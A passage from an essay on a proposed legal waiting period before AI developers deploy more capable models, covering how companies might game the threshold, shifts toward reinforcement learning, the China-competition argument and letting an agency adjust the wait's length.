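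This version also addresses an obvious way to cheat. If the wait applied only to models significantly better than the last one, a company could make many small improvements that each fell below the threshold. annawang would instead compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements would eventually add up and cross the threshold.

The developer could continue training during the wait. Blocking that training too would slow progress more, but annawang expects that developers would then submit fewer versions for testing and that better training methods would accumulate and cause a jump afterwards, much like a hardware overhang.

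Any limit on one part of AI development tends to push effort into another. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic has made this point about limits on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Such limits would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and brings its own alignment problems. They could gain a lot this way. OpenAI's o3 predicted text about as well as GPT-4o but scored 149 on an index of capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning. A company that had to wait for its newest model might similarly assign many more chips to the previous one. This would make the wait less effective but would not obviously make research more dangerous, since people already have some experience with the previous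 model.

The double reversal helps in judging how long the wait should be. If American companies had observed a 60-day wait for years and were still ahead, probably few people would campaign to abolish it because of China. But they might well object to extending it to a year, and with good reason, since the companies' lead is a year at most. The warning about China is therefore a better argument for limiting the wait than for rejecting it.

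Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait. Congress could tell the agency to consider the size of the American lead when it did so, to shorten the wait if a foreign rival caught up, and to extend it if China accepted a similar rule. A critic who still opposed the law would need a different objection, such as distrust of the agency or a belief that the danger is too small to justify any delay, and could argue for it directly.
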